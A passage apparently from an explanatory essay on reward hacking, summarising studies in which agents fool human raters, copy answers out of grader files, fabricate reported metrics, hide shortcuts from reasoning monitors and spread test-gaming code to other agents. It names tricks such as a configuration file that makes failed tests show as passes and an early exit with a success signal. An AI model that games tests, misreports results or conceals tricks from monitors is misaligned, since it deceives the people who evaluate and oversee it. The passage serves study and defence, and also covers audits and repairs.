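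Experts would probably answer more reliably if the designer asked whether a strategy would still work if the suspected flaw were fixed, rather than whether a good player would use it.

### The claw that only seemed to grasp

Inspection assumes that people recognise a degenerate strategy when they see one. A well-known counterexample comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained single agents on people's judgements instead of a written reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the procedure:

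1. The agent acts, at first randomly.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal.
3. The software works out a reward function that best explains the person's choices so far.
4. The agent trains on that reward, and the software asks about the pairs of clips it is least sure of.

For step 3, the researchers assumed that the chance of someone preferring clip 1 is

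e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total estimated rewards in the two clips. If the clips score 2 and 0, the person should pick the first 88 percent of the time. The software adjusts the estimates until such predictions fit the choices that people actually made.

Learning from human choices worked well for some tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand and got a less elegant flip.

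In another task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The people judging it saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. People approved of the fake grasp as they would have of a real one, so the estimated reward was high for both, and the fake one was much easier to learn. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

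A single camera could also mislead someone watching hide-and-seek. If it follows the seekers to the fort, it won't show a ramp disappearing through a far corner. But in a simulator, the viewer can pause, switch cameras or read off the distance between the hand and the object.

The claw example was harder for people to judge than behaviour in an ordinary inspection, because the viewers' choices were the reward and training pushed the agent toward whatever fooled them. The StarCraft team had an advantage when it looked at its battles, since nothing had trained the agents to look as if they were fighting. Designers lose that advantage if they start rewarding agents for passing inspection.

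Watching agents play doesn't reveal every difference between them. Both pairs of language models described earlier set high prices, and only a forced price cut showed how the pairs differed. Inspecting such agents therefore requires intervening in the game.

### Reading what language models write

Language-model agents leave a written record of the commands they ran, the files they opened and often some of their reasoning. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, examined such records from 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models worked alone on multi-step computer tasks that could be solved honestly but also allowed shortcuts. One task was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight commands to do honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its folder, found one that belonged to the grading software and contained the answers, and copied them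 out in two commands.

Thaman's software flagged runs by fixed rules, such as whether the agent had opened the grader's files. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Among the models that showed their reasoning, 72 percent of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, in which the agents mostly described the shortcut as sensible and efficient. One agent that was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy wrote, "I can generate plausible metrics based on the class distribution."

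That sentence describes the exploit plainly, but a reader looking for an admission of cheating would miss it. In the other 28 percent of episodes, the agent gave no rationale, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss them, but the commands were still in the log.

Thaman also checked the rules by hand on 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Of the flagged runs, 47 were real exploits and three were borderline. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit, but with a sample of 50, up to 6 percent of all unflagged runs could contain one, at 95 percent confidence. The rules flagged 6.5 percent of runs in the ordinary version of the tasks, so the true exploit rate could be nearly twice the measured one. When Thaman restricted file access and tightened the checks, the measured rate fell to 0.8 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

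Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what a model is doing, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. How much it reveals varies widely between models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to write programs, using a test system that the models could trick. A language-model judge then compared the tricks in the code with the accompanying reasoning. Two of the models hid or disguised the trick in their reasoning about 30 percent of the time, and the other two did so nearly always, although none had been rewarded for hiding it.

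### Finding and repairing unearned passes

Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 runs in which a language-model agent had passed a benchmark task. They ignored failed runs because they wanted to know whether the agent had passed legitimately. Game designers could choose replays the same way, since an exploit that works will be among the wins.

Software first scanned each run for warning signs, such as a search through the project's version history, which sometimes contained the reference solution. A language model then judged whether the pass was legitimate, and a second tried to overturn the verdict. If they disagreed, a third decided. To call a pass a violation, the judges needed evidence of a specific trick, the agent's intent to use it, and its relevance to the grade. A pass could be unearned without being a violation if the solution was wrong or incomplete.

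Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs independently, which is a direct test of whether people recognise an exploit when they see one. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases, or 87 percent. That sounds high, but both gave most runs the same label, so they would often have agreed by chance. A standard measure called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

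Luo and colleagues report a κ of 0.25, which implies a chance agreement of about 83 percent, so the two people agreed only slightly more often than chance on this question. When they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 of the 39, with a κ of 0.54. One of them was harsher in every disagreement, so they probably saw the same things but applied different thresholds, which a more detailed rule might fix. The automated judges matched all 31 labels on which the two people agreed, but those were presumably the easier cases.

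On one programming benchmark, the audit found violations on 73 percent of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed and 68 percent of those that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed. For their successors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 11 percent and 0 percent. Fable 5.1's rate fell partly because it failed some tasks that Fable 5 had passed by cheating, and the audit counted only passed tasks. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67 percent to 11 percent. The models' set-ups differed, including their access to the internet, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by honesty.

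Luo and colleagues then repaired some of the tasks:

1. They identified the information the agent should not have reached and the route it took.
2. They made the smallest change that would block access to it.
3. They rebuilt the task, replayed the recorded exploit and checked that honest solutions still received full credit.
4. They let agents attempt the task afresh and audited every new pass by the original standard.

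Step 4 catches patches that leave another route open. After the final patches, no attempt reached the protected information, and the judges considered every new pass legitimate. If nobody had passed the repaired task, Luo and colleagues would have called it sealed but not yet ready for use, since the repair might have made it impossible. The evidence comes from three repairs, so it supports the procedure more than any estimate of its success rate.

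### When other agents see the exploit

Catching an exploit may not stop it if other agents can read a record of it. The evidence comes from programming tasks in which language models copied what they saw, without further training. Agents in a game like hide-and-seek can't copy exploits this way because they don't read one another's replays.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, agents could also read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions.

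The table gives results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
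| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat (34 percent) went on to cheat. It is unclear how many did so because of what they had seen. Agents with an empty file cheated in 6 percent of cases in one experiment, but in 33 percent when the instructions added that passing the visible tests counted as acceptance. Seeing a rejected cheat therefore did a lot of harm if 6 percent is the right baseline, but almost none if 33 percent is. The other label experiments are clearer, since most agents copied a cheat even when the file marked it as rejected.

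Vaid offers two explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, which fits the large effect of the labels. The file also contains working code for a test that no program can pass without cheating, and a "rejected" label leaves that code in place. Deleting rejected cheats from the file would help separate the two explanations, and Vaid recommends testing it.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted anything. In an experiment with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Not every model copied the cheating, either. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat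 in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

Hu and colleagues used two of their small trained models as sources of cheats. They showed other models ten passing programs from one source, written for different problems, and counted how often the programs these models then wrote contained a trick that passed the tests without solving the problem. One source mostly used a configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passes, and the other mostly ended the test program early with a success signal.

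| Model that saw the programs | Copied the configuration file | Copied the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looks like a normal part of a test system, while a bare command to quit has no obvious purpose. On hard problems, they also passed programs along a chain of agents. When Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the early exit, the justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain, so a reviewer at the end would see a more convincing case for the trick than one at the start.

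Code review left fewer tricks in the final programs, whether the reviewer was the agent that wrote the code or a separate one. The separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions, so somebody has to inspect their rejections as well as their approvals.
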